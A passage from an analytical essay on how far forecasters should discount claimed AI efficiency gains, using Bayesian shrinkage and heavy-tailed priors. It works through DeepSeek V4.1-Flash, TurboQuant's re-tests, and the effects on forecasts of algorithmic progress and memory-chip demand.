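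*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that this result depends mostly on the choice of prior. A bell curve makes a value ten standard deviations from the centre about 10²² times less likely than the centre, so almost no evidence could overcome it. Yet some things are far better than average. The paper quotes Carl Shulman's example that vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending aimed at saving lives in rich ones.

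The illustrative values imply that a typical claim is 1.4x and that only about one claim in 20,000 reaches 10x. But claims of 10x or more are common, so the bell curve for true gains, the one for errors, or both must understate how often huge values occur.

There is good evidence from outside AI that some distributions of gains have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,505 experiments on changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Most changes did very little, and a few were so much better than the rest that the best-fitting distribution has infinite variance. These were small improvements to a mature product, so they are better evidence about the shape of the distribution of AI gains than about the size of those gains.

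Computer science looks similar over longer periods. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), which draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, finds that around half of all algorithm families have improved little or not at all, while 14% have had transformative improvements. A family's improvements can accumulate over decades, so the share of single announcements that are transformative must be much lower than 14%.

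The transformer is the clearest breakthrough in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates its gain at about 7x, which on a log scale is roughly a fifth of the total gain from better methods over nine years.

How much to shrink a claim depends on the shape of the prior. A bell-curve prior shrinks every claim toward the typical gain by the same proportion. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues' (2019) *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* fits a heavy-tailed prior to the Bing data. This prior shrinks small and middling results almost to nothing but leaves outliers nearly intact, because a huge result is more likely to come from a rare large gain than from extreme noise. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) similarly sets the overall shrinkage from past experiments and adjusts it for each new experiment according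 to the size of its result.

### Ordinary methods, breakthroughs and broken reports

A simple way to give the prior a heavy tail is to mix two kinds of method. For example, 98% of announcements might concern ordinary methods, with the same m and t as before, and 2% might concern breakthroughs. True gains from breakthroughs would typically be 5x, with a spread of 0.5, so most would be between 3x and 8x. The bias and the error stay the same.

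A 10x claim is 3.9 standard deviations above what a forecaster would expect from an ordinary method, but only 0.7 above what they would expect from a breakthrough. A given breakthrough is therefore about 1,300 times as likely to produce the claim as a given ordinary method. The odds that the method is a breakthrough start at 1 to 49 and rise to about 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, and the estimate rises from 2.2x to 6.3x.

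This calculation trusts reports far too much. It assumes that they are rarely off by more than a factor of two or three, but in re-tests one neural network's speedup fell from 1,000x to 7x against a stronger baseline, and a faulty test had made kernels that did nothing look 61,000 times as fast. The errors therefore need a heavy tail as well. A forecaster could assume that 10% of reports are broken and give those an error of 1.5, which means they are often wrong by a factor of 4 or more.

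| Claim | Bell curves only | With rare breakthroughs | With breakthroughs and broken reports | Chance of a breakthrough in the last model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.24x | 0.4% |
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.7x | 1.6x | 8% |
| 10x | 2.2x | 6.3x | 2.6x | 45% |
| 30x | 3.3x | 13x | 1.9x | 21% |

The estimates for small claims hardly change. For large claims, the estimate depends on whether breakthroughs or broken reports are more common. Even though the prior now allows for breakthroughs, a 30x claim again moves the estimate less than a 10x claim does, as in Karnofsky's pattern, because very large gains are rare even among breakthroughs, while a broken report can contain almost any number.

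The 2.6x estimate for a 10x claim combines two possibilities. There's a 55% chance that the method is ordinary and gives around 1.2x, and a 45% chance that it's a breakthrough and gives around 6.5x. Gains between these are very unlikely, so a forecaster should record both outcomes, not just the combined estimate.

The result depends heavily on guesses that are hard to check. If breakthroughs make up 0.5% of announcements instead of 2%, the estimate for the 10x claim falls to 1.6x. If the forecaster assumes that only 2% of reports are broken, because the code is available and outsiders have found no fault in the test, the estimate rises to 4.6x. A forecaster can't do much to improve the first guess, but reading the test code can improve the second a lot.

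Karnofsky answered criticism of the bell curve, in a passage the reply quotes, by saying that every model simplifies and that the question is whether a better one leads to different conclusions. For efficiency claims, the mixture changes one conclusion. It makes 10x claims the kind most worth testing, while under the bell curve they are only slightly more impressive than 2x claims.

Good evidence can also overcome a low starting probability. The reply's example is meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against it being that person may be billions to one beforehand, but a good look is enough to confirm who it is. An independent re-test can likewise confirm a real 5x gain, since ordinary methods almost never produce one under a sound test.

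### Which error costs more

Overestimating and underestimating an efficiency gain by the same factor are equal errors on the log scale, but they can have very different consequences. If an underestimate does three times as much harm as an equally large overestimate, the best single estimate is the 75th percentile of the range rather than the median. For the 2x claim, the 75th percentile is 1.47x. If the overestimate does three times as much harm, the best estimate is the 25th percentile, or 1.06x.

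An official worried about how much China can do with restricted chips might prefer the first number. A cloud company deciding whether it can safely order fewer chips would prefer the second, because running out is worse than having some spare. Both start from the same range, and they should say which number they're using, because otherwise someone else can mistake a cautious planning figure for a best guess and use it in a forecast.

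An AI company that can run the method itself has the least reason to discount the claim. If its serving bill is $10 million a year, a breakthrough that works at 6.5x would save about $8.5 million a year. Even with a 2% chance of success, the expected savings in the first year would exceed the cost of a $100,000 trial. Azevedo and colleagues show that if gains have very heavy tails, many small tests are better than a few thorough ones, because even a small test can detect the largest gains.

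How much evidence to require depends on the cost of switching. With a prior fitted to Bing, Azevedo and colleagues find that if switching is free, a company should adopt any change with a measured gain of at least 0.47 standard errors. If switching costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold is 2.39 standard errors. Making the switch five times as expensive raises the threshold only to 3.61, because the prior barely shrinks the best results.

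*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares several corrections for the winner's curse in simulated experiments and finds that none is best for every purpose. The raw results work well for choosing the best option, provided the errors are of similar size, but predicting how well the winner will perform usually requires a correction. When the options are nearly equal, the best correction is to pick the winner with one part of the data and measure it with another. When one option is far ahead, the uncorrected result is the most accurate. A forecaster who applies the same discount to every claim will therefore make the largest mistakes on the few methods that matter most.

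### Simpler rules

For a forecaster who reads ten announcements a week and won't fit a mixture model to each one, the most common shortcut is to take the square root of the claimed gain, which halves it on a log scale. A 2x claim becomes 1.41x, 4x becomes 2x and 10x becomes 3.2x. This matches the formula exactly when the typical true gain is 1x, reports are unbiased, and the error varies as much as the true gains do.

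With the illustrative values, taking a third of the log gain works better than halving it. This is the same as taking the cube root of the claim, which turns 2x, 4x, 10x and 30x into 1.26x, 1.59x, 2.2x and 3.1x, all close to the bell-curve column in the table. Halving is still much better than accepting the headline or dismissing it. For the 2x claim, halving misses the formula's answer by 0.13 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.22 for dismissing the claim and 0.47 for accepting it.

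Karnofsky objected to fixed discounts because their size has no clear connection to how weak the evidence is or how far the claim lies from the prior. For example, the cube root gives 1.6x for both 4x claims, while the formula gives 2.2x for the careful report and 1.3x for the careless one. But Karnofsky was also sceptical of formulas, and thought that when the inputs are too rough, a well-informed intuition can be more accurate than a calculation that leaves out most of what the forecaster knows. That objection is weaker for efficiency claims than for charities, because re-tests let a forecaster check the inputs within months. It is stronger for claims above 10x, because few re-tests cover them and the answer depends on two rates that nobody has measured.

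Another shortcut is to cap the claim. *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes a rule under which a poorly supported claim that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a claim of 10 times. A 10x cap fits the mixture fairly well, because claims above 10x move the mixture's estimate no further. The cap only makes sense for claims nobody has re-tested.

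## Carrying the update into forecasts of AI progress and chip demand

A forecaster who has cut a 2x claim to 1.25x often has no reason to change the forecast, because it already assumed that methods would keep improving.

### What a trend already contains

Suppose a forecast assumes that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls 3x a year. That rate is an average over years in which researchers announced many methods, so it already includes a normal supply of good ones for next year. If the forecaster also multiplies in every credible 1.25x gain as it comes out, five of them in a year add another factor of about 3 (1.25⁵), and the forecast reaches 9x when the evidence supports 3x.

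Only the surprise should move the forecast:

surprise = ln(actual gain over the period) − ln(gain the trend predicted)

If a 3x annual trend consists of about five 1.25x gains, a year with five such gains leaves the forecast unchanged. A year with seven raises it by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56.

Some forecasters instead start with today's cost and apply a list of specific methods. In these forecasts, each method counts in full after shrinkage, but the forecaster can't also apply the trend to the same period. Bottom-up forecasts tend to underestimate efficiency gains over several years because they can't include methods that don't exist yet.

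An efficiency trend depends on its baseline, which can be out of date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but each is about 2x as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Forecasters estimating how much next year's models will improve on today's should use a trend measured against recent models.

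### How fast methods improve

The familiar estimate of roughly 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. Anson Ho now thinks it is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho compares it with later estimates of 3x by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and 20x by Scher. Ho's best guess is 10x a year once post-training is included, but Ho says this might change from day to day.

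| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Rate per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, on updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining compute | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining compute | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training compute | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

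The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks. A line through a handful of models can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. Continuing at that rate for a year would give a 5¹²-fold gain, or about 244 million. The statistical model in the 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

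Experiments give lower numbers. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6x a year when the data and model size stay fixed. This figure excludes improvements in data, which Ho thinks supply most of the gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the cost halves every six to eight months: Epoch AI's, a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3x a year from *The Price of Progress*. Epoch AI measured training compute, while *The Price of Progress* started from what users pay for answers, so their close agreement may be a coincidence.

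*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, which is faster than Epoch AI's earlier rough estimate of 5x to 10x. The cost fell 16x to 19x a year on mathematics and 7x to 10x on games.

In Roodman and Bye's best-known example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later, or about 80x a year. A forecaster who relied on this example instead of the average would expect prices to fall six times too fast. Costs fall about 75x a year when AI first reaches a score, but only 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

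### Converting a claim into months

Dividing a gain by the trend, in logarithms, gives a sense of its size:

months of trend = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(rate per year)

A true 1.25x gain in training, against a trend of 3x a year, is 12 × 0.223 / 1.099 = 2.4 months.

| True gain on the whole cost | Training, 3x a year | Training, 10x a year | Price, 13x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1x | 1.0 months | 0.5 | 0.4 |
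| 1.25x | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2x | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 4x | 15.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 6x | 19.6 | 9.3 | 8.4 |

A 6x cut in the price of an answer therefore equals about eight months of ordinary progress. A 6x cut in the size of the KV cache saves much less. In the earlier example, where the cache took up 30% of memory, it reduced total memory use by 1.33x. Even if memory were the only cost, that would equal less than a month and a half of the price trend.

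The table gives the size of the gain in months, but how far to bring a forecast forward depends on how much of that gain is a surprise. The shift may be close to zero if the trend would have produced a similar method this year anyway.

It's also a mistake to use the price trend to convert a training gain, or the other way round. A method that halves the cost of training doesn't make the finished model any cheaper to run, and its developer may spend the saving on a bigger model that costs more to run. Prices also depend on profit margins. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. Training and running costs are partly linked in reinforcement learning, because the model writes a lot of text while it trains, so cheaper serving also cuts that part of the training bill.

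### Why small gains add up to a fast trend

Small gains compound, which partly explains how a trend of 3x or 13x a year is possible if re-tests typically find gains of 1.1x or 1.4x. Twelve gains of 1.1x multiply to 3.1x, and a field with thousands of researchers can plausibly produce twelve of those a year.

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design changes could account for this, and thinks most of the gain came from cleaner, better-chosen and synthetic text. Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the original BERT while using 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the large model, so a trend that includes distilled models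 partly reflects which compute researchers count.

Price trends also reflect better hardware. The growth figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that faster memory and better links between chips gave about 1.8x more capacity to serve agents per unit of arithmetic. In *The Price of Progress*, a price decline of 5x to 10x a year shrank to around 3x after the analysis was limited to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices.

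Companies also keep some methods private. A saving like the 2x that Hess reported at OpenAI can lower prices without a paper for outsiders to re-test. Forecasters see private methods only in the trend, but they see public ones twice, in the trend and in the news.

Finally, some gains grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than 100x of efficiency gains since 2012 at small scale, even with generous estimates for data and other changes the researchers didn't test. It extrapolates a gain of 3,360x at 2023 training budgets. Two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance of model size and data, account for 88% of that gain on a log scale.

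The software trend depends partly on growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how AI companies calculate their yearly gains and illustrates the method with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so it reports a gain of 3.3x. But if it ran the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5x.

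Davidson thinks the difference is small when companies measure progress every few months. It would be larger in a forecast that assumes a long freeze in computing power, because methods whose value comes from scaling up would stop improving. Such a forecast should assume slower software progress as well as slower hardware progress.

### Why claimed gains rarely multiply

Efficiency gains reported separately may not multiply when the methods are combined. In the LSTM comparison, gains whose product was 21.7x gave only 7.9x together, so a forecaster who reads about three 2x methods in a month should not assume an 8x gain.

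One reason is that different methods often reduce the same part of a model's compute or memory use. Suppose the KV cache takes up 30% of memory and two methods each make it 4x smaller. Either one alone cuts total memory to 0.775 of the original, a gain of 1.29x. Together they shrink the cache to a sixteenth of its size and total memory to 0.719 of the original, a gain of 1.39x rather than the 1.66x that multiplying the two gains would give. The second method adds only 1.08x because the first had already removed most of the cache.

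Other methods are substitutes. For example, a developer can train a given matrix with Muon or SOAP, but not both. Some methods add nothing because the baseline already includes them, such as 4-bit storage for a cache that is already in 4 bits. A safer approach is to multiply gains only when they apply to different costs, and otherwise count the largest gain plus a little.

### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the memory makers

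Headline claims have had their most visible effect on chip demand. Markets fell after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and TurboQuant in March 2026, and memory shares fell again in September 2026.

On 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, an open model that can handle up to a million tokens of text. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a main KV cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for its predecessor, V4-Flash. The saving came from several changes, including sharing cached results between layers and storing the cache's numbers in 4 bits. The main cache sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, expensive memory mounted next to AI chips. A separate store on cheaper memory and disks, which lets the system resume old conversations, shrank to an eighth of its previous size.

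The reduction to a quarter applies to memory per conversation at the same length of text, and it leaves out the memory for the models' parameters. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main part and is considerably larger than V4-Flash. If, for illustration, V4-Flash had half as many and each parameter took one byte, V4.1-Flash would need 552 gigabytes for its parameters plus 0.89 for each million-token conversation, and V4-Flash would need 276 plus 3.56. The two would need the same total memory at about 100 simultaneous conversations, and V4.1-Flash would need more below that. At 1,000 conversations, V4-Flash would need 2.7 times as much memory as V4.1-Flash.

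DeepSeek's own trend also makes the result less surprising. The report gives a 437-fold reduction since the company's first model, or roughly eightfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold cut takes about eight months.

On Friday 11 September, Samsung shares fell 3.5% and SK Hynix shares 2.2%. The Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026) mentions fears of higher US interest rates as a cause besides DeepSeek. 葉 (2026), in *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* ("AI model said to save memory, Samsung and SK Hynix shares fall"), adds weak US technology shares, rising bond yields and higher oil prices. Moves of 5% or more in a day were still common for both companies. In July, both fell by as much as 9.5% in a day, which The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) attributes to worries about how AI companies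 pay for data centres and about Chinese competitors. A fall of 2% or 3% on a day with so much other news is almost no evidence of what DeepSeek's cache is worth.

Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests supported the model's value for money more than any clear lead in ability. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, describes it as more prone to hallucination than proprietary competitors. DeepSeek moved all requests for its much larger V4-Pro to the new model from 14 September, saying that tests in several places favoured V4.1-Flash on performance, cost and speed. A post on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, points out that the company published no data for this claim. Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of memory use under load. The 890-byte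 figure follows from the public design, so the total saving in a busy service is the more uncertain number.

At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a million tokens cost $0.003 if they are already in the cache, $0.15 if they are new input, and $0.60 if the model writes them. An agent that rereads 100 million cached tokens, takes in 2 million new ones and writes half a million would pay 30 cents for each type. Even if cached tokens became free, its bill would fall only 1.5x, from 90 cents to 60.

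### The rebound argument

Many analysts answered the sell-off with the rebound argument, which the economist William Stanley Jevons made about coal in 1865. He argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power. By the same reasoning, cheaper AI answers would lead people to ask for so many more that companies would buy more chips.

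Whether this happens depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a method makes answers g times cheaper, and use then grows by g^ε, where ε is what economists call the price elasticity of demand. Each answer needs 1/g as many chips, so

chips needed = chips needed before × g^(ε − 1)

If g is 2 and ε is 0.5, the company needs 29% fewer chips. If ε is 1, it needs the same number, and if ε is 1.5, it needs 41% more.

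That formula assumes that the method saves equally on everything, which a KV cache method does not. If the cache takes up 30% of memory and becomes 4x smaller, memory per answer falls 22.5%. If memory makes up half the cost of an answer, the answer gets only 11% cheaper. With ε at 1.5, use rises about 20% and total memory use still falls 7%. Memory makers would sell more only if ε exceeded 2.1. The rebound argument is therefore weaker for suppliers of the resource being saved than for the AI industry as a whole, and the investors who sold memory shares had some justification.

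The evidence on total spending seems to support the rebound argument. While the price of a given ability fell 13x a year, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing grew 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Memory prices also rose. According to 葉, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory chips to rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 58% to 63% in the second, which together would triple them.

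But we can't conclude from these figures that efficiency caused the growth. Models also got much better over the same years, and people would probably have used them more even at constant prices. Some of the spending depends on investors' money and could stop for reasons unrelated to efficiency, which was the market's worry in July. Memory prices can also rise because factories can't expand quickly. The evidence rules out efficiency gains visibly shrinking the industry's purchases, but it doesn't determine ε.

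The shortage does matter for short-term forecasts. While chips are scarce, a company that frees up memory can use it to serve waiting customers and has little reason to cancel orders. Savings are more likely to reduce purchases once supply catches up, so a cache method should affect a forecast of memory sales for 2029 more than one for next quarter.

Partial adoption shrinks the effect further. If companies responsible for 5% of AI memory use cut their needs by 22.5%, the industry needs 1.1% less. With additions growing 2.5x a year, that is less than five days of growth. If every company did it and use didn't change as a result, the reduction would equal 3.3 months of growth.

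### What would justify a large revision

For most long-range forecasts, the assumed trend in efficiency matters far more than any single method. A 100x gain in training efficiency takes 50 months at 3x a year and 24 months at 10x. An unexpected 1.25x gain shortens the 50 months to 48. Forecasters will therefore usually improve a forecast more by deciding between 3x and 10x than by spending the same time on the latest announcement.

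Large revisions after a single development have a poor record. Many people shortened their timelines to advanced AI after the first reasoning models, which, by some estimates, improved results on certain benchmarks as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute would. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, timelines lengthened again in the second half of that year and ended up longer than they had been before reasoning models arrived. The advance was real, so the mistake must have been extrapolating too far from it.

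A single method would justify a large revision if it were worth at least a year of trend, an independent team had confirmed it at a scale near the forecast's, and at least two developers were using it. In training, a year of trend means cutting the total cost at least 3x at equal quality, or more if the faster trend is right. The transformer would have passed this test eventually, though small early experiments would have understated its gains.

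A run of surprises in the same direction is the other good reason to revise the trend. One 6x year could be luck, but if a forecaster expects 3x a year and measured progress comes in at 6x two years in a row, the trend is probably wrong, and correcting it changes every later year of the forecast. A change in what drives the trend also counts, such as a halt in the growth of training compute or AI systems taking over much of the research.

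Officials should plan for the trend before reacting to any announcement. Suppose a rule covers only models that take more than a fixed amount of compute to train, and today's best model took ten times that amount. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, developers will be able to match that model without reaching the limit in about 25 months, even without a breakthrough. An extra 4x gain, confirmed and in public use, would shorten that to 10 months, which is a good reason to review the rule sooner. If the 4x gain appears only in an unconfirmed paper, that is a reason to pay for a re-test, which costs little and leaves the policy unchanged if the gain proves smaller.

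## TurboQuant worked through from announcement to re-test

Google's post of 24 March 2026 brought TurboQuant a huge audience, and investors reacted the next day by selling memory shares. The paper with most of the measurements had been public since April 2025, so a forecaster could have started checking the claim on the morning of the sell-off.

### How TurboQuant shrinks the cache

For each token, the KV cache holds two kinds of list. The keys help the model decide how much weight an earlier token gets, and the values hold what that token contributes. Models usually store each number in these lists in 16 bits. TurboQuant uses about two to four:

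1. It applies a random rotation to each list, treating the list as a point in a space with many dimensions. This spreads any unusually large number across all the others, so that every number follows nearly the same bell curve.
2. It rounds each number to the nearest of a few preset values and stores only which one it chose. With 2 bits there are four, about 0.45 and 1.51 standard deviations either side of zero.
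3. In one version, it spends one of the bits on recording the sign of the leftover error, which removes a bias when the model compares tokens.

Because the bell curve is known in advance, the method needs no training. The average squared error is about 0.9% at 4 bits, 3% at 3 bits and 12% at 2 bits, so removing a bit makes the error three or four times as large.

### From the paper to the share prices

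Zandieh and Mirrokni wrote the 2025 TurboQuant paper with two colleagues. They ran every experiment on one Nvidia A100 chip and tested cache compression on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits and a slight loss at 2.5. In different places, the paper gives the compression as 4x, at least 4.5x and more than 5x, but never as 6x.

The Google post gives "at least 6x", a 3-bit cache with no loss of accuracy, and up to 8x for attention scores. These come from different settings:

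| Bits per number | Saving against 16 bits | Saving against 32 bits | Result at this setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4x | 8x | Attention scores up to 8x faster than at 32 bits |
| 3.5 | 4.6x | 9.1x | Average of 50.06 on a long-text benchmark, the same as uncompressed |
| 3 | 5.3x | 10.7x | No loss of accuracy, according to the post |
| 2.5 | 6.4x | 12.8x | Average of 49.44 on the same benchmark |

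Shrinking a 16-bit cache by at least 6x means storing each value in 2.67 bits or fewer. Neither the paper's lossless setting nor the post's 3-bit cache gets that low. The 8x speed-up matches the ratio of 32 bits to 4. If speed scales inversely with the number of bits, the gain over an ordinary 16-bit cache would be about 4x.

Publicity for TurboQuant then dropped the conditions on its results. Gao, the first author of RaBitQ, an earlier compression method that competes with TurboQuant, writes in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* that Google's promotion reached tens of millions of views on social media. *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* (Gao, Gou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the public claim, which combined the 6x and the 8x, "all with zero accuracy loss", as if one setting gave all three. The claim also left out that the 6x applied only to the cache. VentureBeat changed "at least" 6x to an average,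 and its headline promised 8x faster memory and 50% lower costs. Neither the paper nor the post measures the cost of serving a model.

*A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak et al., 2026) lists share price falls in South Korea and, on 25 March, falls of 3% to 6% for Micron, SanDisk, Western Digital and Seagate. Western Digital and Seagate mainly make hard disks, which the claim barely concerns. On 27 March, a Seoul Economic Daily headline put the actual effect at 2.6x.

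### What a forecaster could have written on 25 March

This March estimate was reconstructed in December, after the outcome was known. To limit hindsight, it uses only the paper, the post and the square-root shortcut, which halves a claimed gain on a log scale.

The first correction is to use the gain at equal quality, 4.6x at 3.5 bits. The second is to compare against a stronger baseline. Serving software can also store the cache in 8 bits, and TurboQuant's saving over that is 8 / 3.5, or 2.3x. The paper's own results include an even stronger baseline, an older method called KIVI. It scored 50.16 with 5 bits, slightly above the uncompressed model, so TurboQuant's advantage over KIVI was only 1.4x.

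The cache is also only part of the memory. In the earlier invented example, where a 16-bit cache takes up 30% of memory, an 8-bit cache cuts the total to 85% of the original and TurboQuant cuts it to 77%, a gain of 1.11x over the 8-bit cache. In long agent sessions, the cache can fill most of the memory, so the number of sessions that fit could rise by nearly the full 2.3x.

The square roots are 2.1x for the cache, 1.05x for an ordinary service and 1.5x for long agent sessions. With the earlier illustrative inputs, the 80% range is a factor of 1.36 in either direction.

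The forecast for memory demand would hardly have moved. If companies with a fifth of the industry's AI memory got the 1.05x gain, the industry would need only 1% less memory, before counting any rebound in demand.

### The dispute with the authors of earlier methods

The first re-tests came in April from researchers whose own methods competed with TurboQuant. That gave them a reason to look for faults, but some of their findings are easy to check.

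The paper reports that RaBitQ took 2,268 seconds to compress 100,000 lists of 1,536 numbers and that TurboQuant took 0.0013 seconds, a ratio of about 1.7 million. Gao quotes an email in which Majid Daliri, TurboQuant's second author, explained that the team had run RaBitQ on a single processor core. TurboQuant had run on the A100, and the paper didn't disclose the difference. When Gao and colleagues ran both methods on an A100, RaBitQ was 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as TurboQuant. TurboQuant's released code took up to about 100 times as long as the paper reported.

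These timings are weak evidence about the sixfold saving because they measure how quickly each method compresses data for a search engine. The cache tests are more relevant. Gao and colleagues report that the cache code couldn't run as released because it depended on an unpublished package and contained several bugs. After repairing it, they hid a sentence in long documents and checked whether an 8-billion-parameter model could find it. The uncompressed model scored 0.987. TurboQuant scored 0.962 in the "3.5-bit" setting. In the "2.5-bit" setting, it scored 0.709 and RaBitQ scored 0.951.

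Those labels describe only the keys. The values had 2 bits in both settings, so the whole cache shrank about 5.8x in the first and 7.1x in the second. In this hostile re-test, nearly sixfold compression therefore did little harm to this small model, but the method broke down at 7.1x, a little beyond the headline figure.

Ben-Basat and colleagues showed that TurboQuant's first two steps are a special case of their own DRIVE and EDEN methods, from 2021 and 2022. When they repeated the paper's accuracy experiments, EDEN did better in every setup they tried. For the two-step version, EDEN's error was only 0.1% to 2.3% lower on lists of 128 numbers. For the version with the correction bit, EDEN at 2 bits beat TurboQuant at 3. The core idea was about four years old, so a forecaster who works from a trend should treat less of the gain as a surprise.

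In May the quantization researcher Dettmers (2026) also reported on social media being unable to replicate the paper. The post includes no data, so it adds little evidence by itself.

Daliri replied on the conference's public review site. According to a second-hand summary, Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, Daliri argued that random rotation was a standard technique older than RaBitQ and that speed was not central to the paper's contribution. Daliri agreed to correct the paper's description of RaBitQ's theory, but complained that the critics had spoken up only after TurboQuant became famous. Gao, however, dates the first request for corrections to May 2025. Gao also says Zandieh promised to fix the description of the speed test, but only after the conference. None of Daliri's four points in the summary addresses the cache results.

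The dispute over credit has almost no bearing on how much memory the method saves. Code that doesn't run and timings nobody can reproduce are good reasons to widen the forecast range.

### The vLLM study of 11 May

On 11 May, Kurtić, Goin and Marques, engineers at the software company Red Hat, published a much larger test, *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, on vLLM's website. They point out that most earlier results came from small models and short texts. They measured quality on four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. The tasks included finding information in texts of up to 256,000 tokens and solving hard problems in mathematics, science and programming that need long answers. They measured speed on two of the models, using H100 chips.

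| Cache format | Cache capacity against 16 bits | Throughput against 16 bits | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary 8-bit format | 2x | About the same | On a par |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4x | 75% to 80% | On a par |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | Up to 3.4x | 75% on the larger model | 1 to 4 points lower on most tests |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | Up to 3.7x | 66% to 73% | Up to about 20 points lower |

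The 3-bit losses were worst on the tasks that small-model tests had left out. A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model lost about 20 points on the hardest mathematics and coding tests but only about 4 on an easier mathematics test. On the long-text task, a similar model's score fell from 45.8% to 31.2%, with most of the drop on the longest texts. The largest model lost up to about 8 points.

TurboQuant is slower because it compresses only the storage, so the chip has to convert the numbers back to 16 bits before each calculation, and longer texts require more conversion. With the 8-bit format, the chip calculates attention directly on the 8-bit numbers. One of the study's charts shows a bigger throughput loss of 40% to 52% on the smaller model, so the size of the slowdown also depends on the test.

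TurboQuant did help when memory ran out, but the 8-bit format helped more. In a burst of requests to a 70-billion-parameter model on four chips, the slowest requests took about 17 seconds to return a first token with the 16-bit cache, less than 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant, and about 1.3 seconds with the 8-bit format.

At equal quality, TurboQuant gave 2.4x the room instead of 6x, a retained share of ln 2.4 / ln 6 = 49%. Compared with the 8-bit format, it gave 1.2x the room and reduced throughput by a fifth to a quarter.

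### AMD's long agent sessions

A month later, engineers at AMD found conditions in which TurboQuant clearly beat the 8-bit format (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026, *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*). They first rewrote the software, making it up to 3.6 times as fast as vLLM's open-source version on AMD's chips. They also left out the correction bit because it lowered accuracy at 4 bits. Then they simulated 100 long conversations, with 32 active at a time. Each conversation had about 25,000 tokens of its own history and six rounds of questions.

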